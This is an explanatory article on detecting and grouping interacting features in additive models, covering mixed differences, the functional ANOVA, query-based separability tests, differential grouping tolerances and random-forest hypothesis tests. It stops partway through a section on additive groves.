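# Grouping Interacting Features in Additive Models

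## Additive models, interactions and partial separability

An additive model predicts an outcome by adding up one function of each input feature. A model of house prices might add separate functions of floor area, building age and household income in the district. Such models appeal to people who have to justify predictions, for example in healthcare or finance, because they can plot each function as a curve and study it separately.

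A model that sums one function per feature fails when features interact. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) found in Californian housing data that the effect of location on price is not the sum of a latitude effect and a longitude effect. The model may still split into a sum if latitude and longitude share one function and the other features keep their own. Grouping interacting features means finding out which features have to share a function.

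### One curve per feature

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write an additive model of $D$ features as

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + \sum_{d=1}^{D} f_d(x_d).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $f_d$ is a term, or "shape function". The link function $g$ is a fixed transformation of the output. For a numerical outcome it usually leaves the prediction unchanged, and for a yes/no outcome it is usually the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. A model of this form is called a generalized additive model, or GAM. A term can be a smooth spline, a set of small decision trees or, in a neural additive model, a small neural network. It can have any shape, as long as its only input is its own feature.

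In an additive model, changing $x_j$ from $a$ to $b$ while holding the other features fixed changes the output by $f_j(b) - f_j(a)$, whatever values the other features have, because all the other terms cancel. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) states this as a proposition for the log-odds case. The plot of $f_j$ therefore shows the full effect of $x_j$ on the log-odds.

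The overall height of each curve is arbitrary because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, adding a constant to one term and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Modelers therefore usually shift each curve to average zero and adjust the intercept $\beta_0$ to compensate.

### What counts as an interaction

Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, says that two features interact when the effect of changing one of them depends on the value of the other. The mixed difference puts a number on this. It is the effect of moving both features together, minus the effects of moving each alone:

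$$M_{ij} = f(x_i+\Delta x_i,\, x_j+\Delta x_j) - f(x_i+\Delta x_i,\, x_j) - f(x_i,\, x_j+\Delta x_j) + f(x_i, x_j),$$

with all other features fixed. The two features do not interact if $M_{ij}$ is zero for every starting point and every pair of moves.

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use a function small enough to work through by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + 2x_2x_3.$$

Moving $x_1$ and $x_2$ together changes $f$ by $\Delta x_1 + 2\,\Delta x_2\, x_3$. The separate moves change it by $\Delta x_1$ and by $2\,\Delta x_2\, x_3$, so $M_{12} = 0$. The same cancellation gives $M_{13} = 0$. For $x_2$ and $x_3$ the joint move changes $f$ by $2(x_2+\Delta x_2)(x_3+\Delta x_3) - 2x_2x_3$, and subtracting the two separate effects leaves

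$$M_{23} = 2\,\Delta x_2\,\Delta x_3.$$

For example, $f$ is 3 when all three features equal 1. Raising only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ to 2 increases $f$ to 5, and raising both to 2 increases it to 9. The joint gain is 6, while the separate gains add up to 4. The mixed difference is the extra 2.

For smooth functions, Friedman's formal condition for an interaction between $x_i$ and $x_j$ is that the square of the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$ has a positive average over the inputs. In the example, this derivative is 2 for the pair $(x_2, x_3)$ and 0 for the other pairs. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, warn that the condition does not apply to neural networks with the common ReLU activation. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere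 even when features interact. Finite differences can still detect interactions in these networks.

A mixed difference that is zero everywhere also shows how to split the function. Pick reference values $a$ for $x_i$ and $b$ for $x_j$, leave the other features out of the notation, and rearrange $M_{ij} = 0$:

$$f(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i, b) + f(a, x_j) - f(a, b).$$

The first piece does not involve $x_j$, and the other two do not involve $x_i$. So two features do not interact if and only if $f$ is a sum of two functions, one without $x_i$ and one without $x_j$. Sorokina and colleagues start from this form because it extends to larger sets. $K$ features have a $K$-way interaction if $f$ cannot be written as a sum of functions that each omit at least one of them. The function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$ has all three pairwise interactions but no three-way interaction. A $K$-way interaction, however,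 requires every smaller interaction among the same features.

### From separate features to separate groups

Two sets of features that together cover all the inputs are additively separable if $f$ is a function of the first set plus a function of the second. Friedman notes that this holds whenever no feature in one set interacts with any in the other, and that one can then study each set on its own. To apply the mixed difference to sets, one moves all the features of one set at once, then all those of the other, then both. In the running example, $\{x_1\}$ is additively separable from $\{x_2, x_3\}$, but $\{x_2\}$ is not additively separable from $\{x_1, x_3\}$.

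Splitting as far as possible gives a group-additive model,

$$f(x) = f_1(x_{G_1}) + f_2(x_{G_2}) + \dots + f_k(x_{G_k}),$$

where the groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$ are disjoint and cover all the features. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, call the version with two groups a generalized groupwise additive model. The number of groups in the finest possible split places a model on a range. With as many groups as features it is an ordinary additive model, which Sivill and Flach call fully separable. With one group it is fully non-separable. The running example has two groups out of a possible three.

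Friedman's own test function is partially separable. It is the sum of four terms: a sine wave in $x_1$ times a cosine wave in $x_2$, a multiple of $x_3^2$, a product of three factors that contain $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ respectively, and a sine whose argument contains the product of $x_8$ and a slightly shifted $x_7$. The eight features therefore fall into four groups of at most three, and each group can be considered separately. Sorokina and colleagues analyzed a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles and found that two of the angles interact with nothing, while the other six form a single six-way interaction. That model is also partially separable, but nearly all of its complexity is in the group of six.

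Two features can also end up in the same group without interacting. In $\sin(x_1 + x_2) + x_1x_3$, another example from Sorokina and colleagues, $x_2$ and $x_3$ do not interact, but both interact with $x_1$, so the function cannot be split into terms on disjoint groups of features. It is still a sum of two-feature terms that share $x_1$. GA²M, an extension of the GAM that adds selected pairwise terms to the single-feature curves, allows this overlap, but a group-additive model does not.

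### The scale of the output

Whether a model separates depends on the scale of its output. The product $x_1x_2$ of two positive factors has the mixed difference $\Delta x_1\,\Delta x_2$, but its logarithm, $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, has none. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) blends the two scales as $(1-\lambda)\log(x_1x_2) + \lambda x_1x_2$. The interaction keeps the same pattern for every nonzero $\lambda$ and grows stronger as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The scale also matters with noisy data. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 outcomes $y = \exp(x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise})$. A regression for $\log y$ gives an interaction coefficient of −0.018, indistinguishable from zero, but the same regression for $y$ gives a significant interaction.

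Classifiers run into this constantly, because the link function separates the scale on which the model adds from the scale on which people read its predictions. Take a model that is additive in log-odds, with a baseline of −4 and two yes/no features, A and B, that each add 2:

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| A only | −2 | 0.119 |
| B only | −2 | 0.119 |
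| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

The mixed difference is zero in log-odds but 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.280 in probability. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses the mixed difference in probability to measure whether two treatments interact on the additive scale. It also gives a multiplicative measure, $p_{11}p_{00}/(p_{10}p_{01})$, which equals 1 when there is no interaction and is 0.63 here. The interaction is therefore positive in absolute risk, negative in relative risk and absent in odds.

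(With a baseline of −2 instead of −4, the probabilities would be 0.119, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.881, and their mixed difference would be exactly zero by symmetry. One zero at one starting point proves nothing.)

Changing the scale often moves an interaction rather than removing it. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. If both measures above show no interaction, then $(p_{10}-p_{00})(p_{01}-p_{00}) = 0$, so one of the factors has no effect when it acts alone. The running example is similar. For positive inputs, $\log(2x_2x_3)$ splits into a sum of single-variable terms, but in $\log(x_1 + 2x_2x_3)$ every pair of variables interacts, which leaves a single group of three.

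*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome eliminates it. Reversals, in which an effect changes direction, are never removable. If a treatment helps men on average and harms women, no measurement scale will make its effect the same for both. The genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the "exclusive or" pattern as the simplest case, where a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. The sign flips on every scale that preserves the order of the outcomes. A claim that two groups of features separate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output's scale, and interactions with a reversal are the most worth taking at face value.

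### The region of inputs

The range of the features matters too. If $x_3$ varies only between 1 and 1.1, the mixed difference in the running example is at most 0.2 for a unit move in $x_2$, while the direct effect is about 2. Someone who treats two features as separable when their mixed difference is below some tolerance might well put $x_2$ and $x_3$ in different groups. In artificial data containing the term $\log(x_3 + x_5)$, Sorokina and colleagues' test did not detect the interaction because $x_5$ ranged only from 0.6 to 1.

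A strong interaction can also disappear when the input space is split into regions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals by hour of the day. On working days rentals peak at the morning and evening commutes, and on days off they rise to one broad peak around midday. Hour and type of day interact, so a single curve for the hour averages two different patterns. Within working days alone, one curve captures the pattern. *Regionally Additive Models* (Gkolemis, Tzerefos and colleagues, 2023) had earlier fitted a separate curve for a feature in each such region.

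### Interaction is not correlation

Interaction is a property of the function, while correlation is a property of the data, and either can occur without the other. Sivill and Flach give an example of each case. In $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with $x_2$ always equal to a multiple of $x_3$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are perfectly correlated but do not interact, because every mixed difference is zero. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with three independent features, $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact but are uncorrelated.

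Interactions and correlations between features are easy to confuse because they can offset each other in measures of accuracy. König and colleagues consider $Y = X_1 + X_2 + cX_1X_2$, where both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and covariance $\beta$. Each feature alone explains half the variance of $Y$, and the two together explain all of it, both when $c = \beta = 0$ and when $c = \sqrt{6}$ and $\beta = 0.5$. In the second case, the interaction adds as much joint predictive power as the correlation removes by making the features partly redundant. Comparing the accuracy of models trained on different subsets of features therefore cannot distinguish these cases.

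Correlation does harm additive models in another way. If two features are nearly identical, the fit can shift an effect from one curve to the other with almost no loss of accuracy, so neither curve is very reliable. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a central obstacle to interpreting additive models. The problem is separate from interaction and arises even when the true function is additive.

### The functional ANOVA decomposition

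Mixed differences show whether features interact. To say how much of a function is interaction, statisticians use the functional ANOVA decomposition (from "analysis of variance"), which writes any function as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus a component for each pair, and so on up to all the features at once:

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

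Many such decompositions exist, and *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) sets out the best-known one, which assumes independent features. The constant is the average of $f$. The component for a set of features is the average of $f$ given those features, minus all the components for smaller subsets. The components are then uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of $f$.

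If the features of the running example have means $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$, the main effects are $x_1 - \mu_1$, $2\mu_3(x_2-\mu_2)$ and $2\mu_2(x_3-\mu_3)$. The only interaction component is $2(x_2-\mu_2)(x_3-\mu_3)$. If each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the main effects of $x_2$ and $x_3$ vanish, and the best additive model captures 1/5 of the variance. Shifting the input distribution so that all means are 3, without changing the function, raises this share to 73/77, or about 95%.

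The split between main effects and interaction therefore depends on the data, but the three components that involve $x_2$ or $x_3$ always add up to $2x_2x_3$ minus a constant. In general, a function of independent features is group-additive exactly when every component that mixes features from different groups is zero.

When features are dependent, the simple averages no longer give uncorrelated components. König and colleagues avoid this problem for two groups by fitting the best group-additive approximation and defining the pure interaction as the remainder. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) stress in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that if there is a remainder when each feature has only its own curve, no unique set of curves describes the model perfectly.

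Tsang and colleagues trace the study of interactions to nineteenth-century agricultural trials in which John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert compared combinations of treatments at Rothamsted, England. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher argued that only such factorial designs can reveal interactions, and developed the analysis of variance to find them. John Tukey published a test of additivity in 1949, and Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models in 1986.

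In 2004 Giles Hooker applied the same tools to black-box models, which one can evaluate but not read. His score for a set of features measures how much accuracy one loses by replacing the learned function with its best approximation that lacks the interaction. If the loss is small, a sum of simpler functions can replace the black box, and one can plot those functions. The method requires a lot of computation because it evaluates the model on a full grid of combinations of the tested features. Many of those combinations may also lie far from any real data. Later researchers have looked for ways to query a fitted function with less computation, or have avoided the grid by retraining the model without the interaction.

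## Testing separability by querying a fitted function

The simplest query test for an interaction between two features computes the mixed difference of the fitted function. It evaluates the function at the four corners of a rectangle, formed by two values of each feature with all other features held fixed. If the two features do not interact, the outputs at any three corners determine the fourth.

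### The four-point test

Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, use this test to recover physics formulas from tables of numbers. A table seldom contains all four corners of a rectangle, so they first train a neural network on the table and then query the network. To test whether a set of features $A$ separates from the set $B$ of all the others, they take the mean of each feature as its reference value $c$ and compute, for every data point,

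$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\left| f(x_A, x_B) - f(x_A, c_B) - f(c_A, x_B) + f(c_A, c_B) \right|}{f_{\text{rms}}},$$

where $f_{\text{rms}}$ is the root mean square of the outputs. They accept the split if the root mean square of $\Delta$ over the data is less than ten times the network's validation error, which is its error on data held back from training.

In the running example, $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, splitting $x_2$ from the other two features leaves $2(x_2-c_2)(x_3-c_3)$ in the numerator. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the test gives about 0.89, far above any sensible tolerance. Splitting off $x_1$ gives exactly zero for the true function, but a trained network only approximates that function and will give a small positive number, which is why the tolerance is linked to the validation error. Their networks had errors between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ of the typical output,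 so with the least accurate ones the test could miss an interaction that contributes nearly 1% of the output.

When there are more than two features, Udrescu and Tegmark try every way of dividing them into two sets. For $n$ features there are $2^{n-1}-1$ such divisions, which is 31 for six features and more than half a million for 20. In *A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2019), Ren, Chen and colleagues prove that a set of features separates from all the remaining features if and only if the mixed difference between the two sets is zero everywhere. A test between two smaller sets is inconclusive, because a third feature may link them.

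The same four queries can test for a product instead of a sum. Predicting the fourth corner as $f(x_A,c_B)\,f(c_A,x_B)/f(c_A,c_B)$ amounts to testing additivity on a logarithmic scale. For Newton's law of gravitation, the product test split the rescaled force into a function of the mass ratio times a function of the remaining variables.

In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) replace the fixed tolerance for each split with a comparison of the mismatches of all candidate decompositions. They try the most accurate decomposition and judge the resulting formulas by both accuracy and simplicity. They also observe that overfitting noise usually hides a real split and seldom suggests a false one. Errors in the fit therefore tend to make groups too large.

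Some methods have a second source of error because they average the output at each corner over a random sample of values for the other features. If each corner uses its own sample, the sampling noise can hide the mixed difference. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) recommends using the same sample at all four corners, so that much of the noise cancels. The gain depends on the errors at neighboring corners being more strongly correlated than those at opposite corners.

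### The mixed derivative and its score

The mixed difference divided by both step sizes approaches the mixed partial derivative, $f_{xy} = \partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial y$, as both steps shrink to zero. For a smooth function, the mixed difference is the integral of $f_{xy}$ over the rectangle, so the four-point test adds up over an area the interaction that a derivative test measures at single points.

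Tsang and colleagues trace derivative tests of fitted models to Ai and Norton, who applied them to logit and probit regressions in 2003, and to Gevrey and colleagues, who applied them to shallow neural networks in 2006. For smooth models, software can compute the derivative exactly, without any choice of step size. Its magnitude is hard to judge, though, because it depends on the units of the features and the output. Udrescu and colleagues remove the units with the score

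$$S = \frac{|f_{xy}|^2}{|f_{xx} f_{yy}| + |f_{xy}|^2}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the interaction with the curvature in each feature separately. Rescaling $x$, $y$ or $f$ doesn't change the score, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A median score below 0.1 over the data is treated as evidence of additivity, a threshold chosen by experiment. For $x^2 + y^2 + cxy$ the score is $c^2/(4+c^2)$, which is below 0.1 when $|c|$ is less than about 0.67.

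They use this score to detect functions of the form $F[g(x)+h(y)]$, which become additive after an unknown transformation of the output. For plain additive separability, they keep the four-point test. The ratio of the two first derivatives of $F[g(x)+h(y)]$ is $g'(x)/h'(y)$, so the logarithm of this ratio is a sum of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$. The score tests whether the logarithm has this additive form.

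When applied directly to a model, the score is only informative where the function curves in both features. For the additive function $x + y$, all three second derivatives are zero, so $S$ is zero divided by zero. A network fitted to this function will have small accidental curvatures, so $S$ could be anything between 0 and 1.

The score fails in the same way on ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In $\max(0, x+y)$, the whole interaction is in the kink along the line $x+y=0$, and sampled points will almost never fall on that line. The mixed difference over the rectangle with corners $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, which crosses the kink, is $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$, so it detects the interaction. Derivative-based tests therefore need a network trained with a smooth activation, such as tanh or softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$.

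### A comparison of eight tests

Khoo, Low and Bressan (2023), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, measured how much the choice between differences and derivatives matters. They built 3,744 functions of two or three variables by adding and multiplying simple pieces such as powers, sines, exponentials and logarithms. Half of the functions were additively separable. For each function they trained a small softplus network on 30 random values of each input between −3 and 3, and then ran eight tests on the network.

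Four of the tests use finite differences, with or without dividing by the step sizes. They take as opposite corners either every pair of test points or each test point and the median. The other four compute the exact mixed derivative in different ways. For each test, Khoo and colleagues used a threshold at which no interacting function passed as separable. All the errors are therefore separable functions that the test failed to recognize, and the third column below can be calculated from the accuracy.

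| Test | Accuracy | Separable functions recognized | Seconds per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences, all pairs of points | 0.865 | 73% | 48.3 |
| The same, divided by step sizes | 0.765 | 53% | 52.2 |
| Differences from the median | 0.726 | 45% | 0.0034 |
| The same, divided by step sizes | 0.657 | 31% | 0.0032 |
| Exact derivative (four methods) | 0.634 | 27% | 0.0025 to 136 |

Khoo and colleagues attribute the ranking to step size. For example, the product of $(x/3)^3$ and $(y/3)^3$, two of their building blocks, has a mixed derivative of about 0.0008 at $x = y = 0.5$, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Its mixed difference over the rectangle from 0 to 3 in both variables is 1. Dividing the difference by the step sizes removes part of this advantage, and it also magnifies the network's error when a step is small.

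The accuracies are probably optimistic, since the thresholds come from the same functions. The networks also had little training data, which may have hurt the derivatives in particular, because a network can match a function's values well but its curvature badly. Still, the advantage of large steps follows from the mathematics. A derivative test also missed an interaction in bankruptcy data, so derivatives don't fail only on artificial functions. Khoo and colleagues recommend differences from the median when time is short.

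### Tolerances and rounding error

In large-scale optimization, researchers run the four-point test on functions of a thousand variables or more. They want to minimize a function they can evaluate but not inspect, and if they know which variables interact, they can search each group separately. The standard method is differential grouping, which Omidvar, Li and Mei (2014) introduced in *Cooperative Co-Evolution With Differential Grouping for Large Scale Optimization*. It treats two variables as interacting when the absolute mixed difference, $\lambda$, exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

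Here the computer evaluates the true function, so there is no fitting error. In theory $\varepsilon$ could be zero, but in practice it must be positive to allow for rounding error. Computers usually store about 16 significant digits, so the absolute error grows with the size of the number. Near $10^{15}$, neighboring floating-point numbers are 0.125 apart. If a separable function takes values of that size, subtracting them can easily give 0.125 or more when the exact answer is zero. With a fixed tolerance of 0.001, the test would then report interactions that do not exist.

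Omidvar, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *DG2*, compute a tolerance for each pair of variables from the four function values involved. The lower bound on the rounding error, $e_{\text{inf}}$, treats the function values as exact and includes only the error from the subtractions. It is about $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ times the larger of the two sums of opposite corners. The upper bound, $e_{\text{sup}}$, also includes error in computing the function itself. Because the number of arithmetic operations inside a black box is unknown, they assume that it is proportional to the number of variables $n$ and that the error grows with the square root of the number of operations. For 1,000 variables, the bound is about $3.5 \times 10^{-15}$ times the largest of the four values.

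For function values near $10^{15}$, a mixed difference below about 0.44 therefore counts as zero and one above about 3.5 counts as an interaction. For the uncertain cases in between, the tolerance is a weighted average,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\eta_0\, e_{\text{inf}} + \eta_1\, e_{\text{sup}}}{\eta_0 + \eta_1},$$

where $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$ count the pairs already classified with confidence as separable and as interacting. If most clear cases are separable, the tolerance moves toward the lower bound. Omidvar and colleagues also reuse corners that different rectangles share, which reduces the number of evaluations from $2n(n-1)$ to $(n^2+n+2)/2$. For 1,000 variables that is 500,501 instead of almost two million.

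Sun, Omidvar and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Threshold Parameter Estimation with Recursive Differential Grouping for Problem Decomposition*, use only an upper bound, and apply it to a method that searches recursively over sets of variables. Two of their benchmark functions each have 1,000 variables in 20 groups of very unequal weight. On one of them, an earlier method used a single tolerance of about 1.5 million for the whole function, but rounding differences exceeded it, so the method put all 1,000 variables in one group. The adaptive tolerance recovered every group. On the other function, it misclassified 200 variables as separable because their interactions were no larger than the rounding error.

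A mixed difference above the bound thus shows an interaction, but one below it does not show separability. In this case the 200 variables hardly affected the output, so the mistake did little harm. In general, Omidvar and colleagues consider a tolerance that is too high worse than one that is too low, because a missed interaction misdirects the search, while a false one only makes a group larger than necessary.

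For a fitted model, ordinary rounding error is tiny compared with fitting error, but it can matter when large neural networks run at reduced numerical precision. *Finite Interaction Lens* (2026) shows that error cannot change which interaction ranks first if the largest exceeds the second largest by more than twice the maximum error. In 80 comparisons on synthetic data, all 13 numerical methods picked the correct largest interaction. Grouping, however, depends on deciding whether a small interaction is really zero, which is harder than finding the largest one.

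### A hypothesis test for random forests

A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Its predictions would change somewhat with a new sample of data, so even a forest trained on additive data will show nonzero mixed differences. Mentch and Hooker (2016), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, test whether the differences are larger than this variation can explain. They rely on an earlier result that the forest's predictions are approximately normally distributed if each tree uses a suitably small subsample.

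For two features the test works as follows. Choose $N_1$ values of the first and $N_2$ of the second, and let the forest predict at all $N = N_1N_2$ combinations. If $\hat F_{ij}$ is the prediction at row $i$ and column $j$ of this grid, compute

$$\hat F_{ij} - \hat f_{i\cdot} - \hat f_{\cdot j} + \bar F,$$

that is, the prediction minus its row average and its column average, plus the overall average. Under additivity, every such entry of the true function is zero. On a $2 \times 2$ grid each entry is a quarter of the mixed difference, up to sign, so this is the four-point test extended to more points.

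All these subtractions are linear, so one matrix can perform them. With the predictions stacked in a vector $V$, row by row, the difference matrix is

$$D = I_N - I_{N_1} \otimes \tfrac{1}{N_2} J_{N_2} - \tfrac{1}{N_1} J_{N_1} \otimes I_{N_2} + \tfrac{1}{N} J_N,$$

where $I$ is an identity matrix, $J$ is a square matrix of ones and $\otimes$ places a copy of the second matrix, scaled by the corresponding entry, at each entry of the first. The test statistic is

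$$T = (DV)^\top \left(D \hat\Sigma D^\top\right)^{-1} (DV).$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance of the predictions, which one can obtain from the trees of the same forest, without training another. The inverse must be a generalized inverse because the entries of $DV$ sum to zero along every row and column. If the function is additive on the grid, $T$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(N_1-1)(N_2-1)$ degrees of freedom. A $4 \times 4$ grid has nine degrees of freedom, so the test rejects additivity at the 5% level if $T$ exceeds 16.92.

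Rows and columns can also stand for sets of features, so the test can check a proposed grouping directly. Mentch and Hooker used data on Wood Thrush population changes to test whether three pollution measures separate from elevation and bird abundance. The statistic was 52.30, above the critical value of 16.92, so the two sets interact. Further tests, which allowed each side to interact with the remaining features, found an interaction between mercury and acid deposition and another between soil pH and those two pollutants.

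In simulations with $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \beta X_1X_2$ plus a little noise, the test performed almost as well as the standard $t$-test in a linear regression, which has the advantage of assuming the correct formula. With 500 observations, it rejected additivity in 4.7% of data sets when $\beta = 0$ and in 99.8% when $\beta = 1$. With 1,000 observations, it was too conservative, falsely rejecting additivity in 2.0% of data sets.

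The test misses more interactions as noise increases. For $Y = X_1X_2$ with both features between 0 and 1 and 500 observations, it detected the interaction in every data set when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, in 70% at 0.25 and in 8.5% at 0.5. The largest rectangle on the grid ran from 0.2 to 0.8 in each feature, so the mixed difference was at most 0.36, less than the largest noise standard deviation. For the product of three features, the pairwise test detected an interaction in 94.8% of data sets at the lowest noise level and in 0.7% at the middle one.

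A finer grid helps, but it requires estimating the covariance of many predictions, which is difficult. Mentch and Hooker therefore project the differences onto a few random directions, calculate a p-value, and average the p-values over many repetitions. On a $10 \times 10$ grid, this raised the detection rate for $X_1X_2$ from 8.5% to 30.5% at the highest noise level and from 70% to 93% at the middle level. The averaged p-value needs its own cutoff, 0.485 for 1,000 projections, because the average of many p-values stays close to 0.5 when there is no interaction.

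These results matter for grouping because additivity is the test's null hypothesis. Someone who puts two features in separate groups whenever the test fails to reject will split many interacting pairs if the data are noisy. Testing many pairs causes the opposite error. Forty features form 780 pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 39 false interactions on average if the model were fully additive.

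*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of language models' answers to questionnaires, tests 738 combinations of attributes at once. To limit false interactions, it puts the results on a common scale and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the largest score that chance alone would produce. The probability of at least one false interaction is then about 5%. This guarantee fails when additive scores are rounded to a few answer categories. Suppose two attributes each add 0.4 to a score of 0, and the answers are whole numbers. One attribute alone leaves the answer at 0, but both together raise it to 1, which is a real interaction in the answers even though the underlying scores are additive.

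### Queries far from the data

Every test so far combines feature values freely, so it may query the model at points unlike any in the data. For example, if two houses in the Californian data are in Eureka, on the northern coast, and San Diego, in the far south, exchanging their longitudes puts the first in Nevada and the second in the Pacific. The model will predict a price for both, but no data constrained those predictions. Udrescu and colleagues warn that a neural network can become quite inaccurate where training data are scarce or where it has to extrapolate.

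If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ fit equally well, though only the first is additive. A four-point test correctly identifies which of the two a network has learned. This result is useful for explaining the network, but it gives no information about the process that produced the data.

Published success rates mostly do not reflect this difficulty. Udrescu and Tegmark drew most of their inputs uniformly between 1 and 5, and Khoo and colleagues drew theirs uniformly between −3 and 3. When inputs are independent and uniform, every rectangle within the sampled range lies in a region the data cover. These experiments did not test strongly correlated features, which are a harder case.

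Mentch and Hooker advise placing grid points close to the observed data but away from the edges, where forests predict poorly. The points should not coincide with training points either, because fully grown trees overfit there and can create the appearance of an interaction. One can also give more weight to grid points in dense regions. But if two features are highly correlated, only small rectangles have all four corners near the data, and small steps performed badly in the 2023 comparison.

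### Interactions in a small region

A test can also miss an interaction because no query reaches it. Suppose two features range uniformly from 0 to 1, and the model is additive except for a bonus of 1 when both exceed 0.9. The bonus applies to 1% of the inputs. A rectangle with two random points as opposite corners detects the interaction only if each feature has one value above 0.9 and one below, which happens about 3% of the time. A 95% chance of detecting it requires about 91 random rectangles. With the reference point at the mean, as in Udrescu and Tegmark's test, the same chance requires 299 data points.

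Differential grouping as Omidvar and colleagues implement it would always miss this interaction, because it uses one rectangle per pair, from the lower limit of each variable to the midpoint of its range, and so tests no values above 0.5. It also holds the other variables at their lower limits, which can hide an interaction too. For example, in $x_1x_2x_3$, the first two features appear separable whenever $x_3 = 0$. A single rectangle can fail even where the interaction is strong. For $x_2\sin(2\pi x_1)$, a step of 1 in $x_1$ always gives zero, because the sine returns to the same value.

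The way a test summarizes its results also matters. In the bonus example, the median mismatch over the data is zero, while the root mean square is 0.1 before any normalization. A maximum would preserve the full value of 1, but it would also preserve the worst extrapolation error. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* takes the maximum in each direction over different settings of the other features, so an interaction in a single setting still counts.

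Taking a large number of groups as proof of a simple model is therefore risky. *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026) runs a version of differential grouping on a fitted model and reports the share of feature pairs that are in different groups. For the running example, the correct figure is two pairs out of three. The paper warns that a high share may reflect missed interactions instead of additive structure.

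## Testing separability by comparing refitted models

A refit test trains two models on the same data, one that can use an interaction and one that cannot, and compares their accuracy on held-out data. If the restricted model predicts just as well, the data give no evidence that the interaction is needed. Sorokina and colleagues introduced the approach in 2008, partly to avoid queries in regions without data, since both models only have to predict real observations.

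### The restricted model

To test $x_i$ and $x_j$, one compares an unrestricted model $F$ with a restricted model of the form

$$R_{ij}(x) = g(x_{\setminus i}) + h(x_{\setminus j}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ means all features except $x_i$. Each part can combine its features in any way, so the restricted model can contain every interaction except those that involve both $x_i$ and $x_j$.

A function $f$ can be written as $g(x_{\setminus i}) + h(x_{\setminus j})$ exactly when every mixed difference in $x_i$ and $x_j$ is zero. In this form, changing $x_i$ affects only $h$ and changing $x_j$ affects only $g$, so the effect of changing both is the sum of their separate effects.

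Conversely, if every mixed difference is zero, reference values $a$ for $x_i$ and $b$ for $x_j$ split the function as before, now with the remaining features $z$ included:

$$f(x_i, x_j, z) = \underbrace{f(a, x_j, z)}_{g(x_{\setminus i})} + \underbrace{f(x_i, b, z) - f(a, b, z)}_{h(x_{\setminus j})}.$$

This split needs a full product domain, meaning that every value of $x_i$ can occur with every value of $x_j$ and $z$. Real data often have gaps. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give a credit example with two features, the number of payments over 60 days late and the number 30 to 59 days late. The probability of default is 0 with no late payments, 0.3 with one of the longer delays, 0.2 with one of the shorter delays and 0.35 with one of each. The mixed difference is −0.15, so the features interact. But if no customer in the data has one of each,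 a sum of two functions fits every observation exactly, and the refit test finds nothing. (Chen and Ye respond by adding monotonicity requirements to the test.)

### Additive groves

The comparison is fair only if the restricted model does as well as the unrestricted one whenever the interaction is absent. Most learning methods don't meet this condition. In a single decision tree, two features can interact only if they appear on the same branch, so the obvious restriction is to ban the second feature from any branch that already uses the first. Suppose A and B both matter but do not interact, and A matters more. The tree may split on A at the root, after which it can never use B. This lowers its accuracy, which the test mistakes for evidence of an interaction. Averaging many such trees doesn't help, because most of them also split on A at the root.

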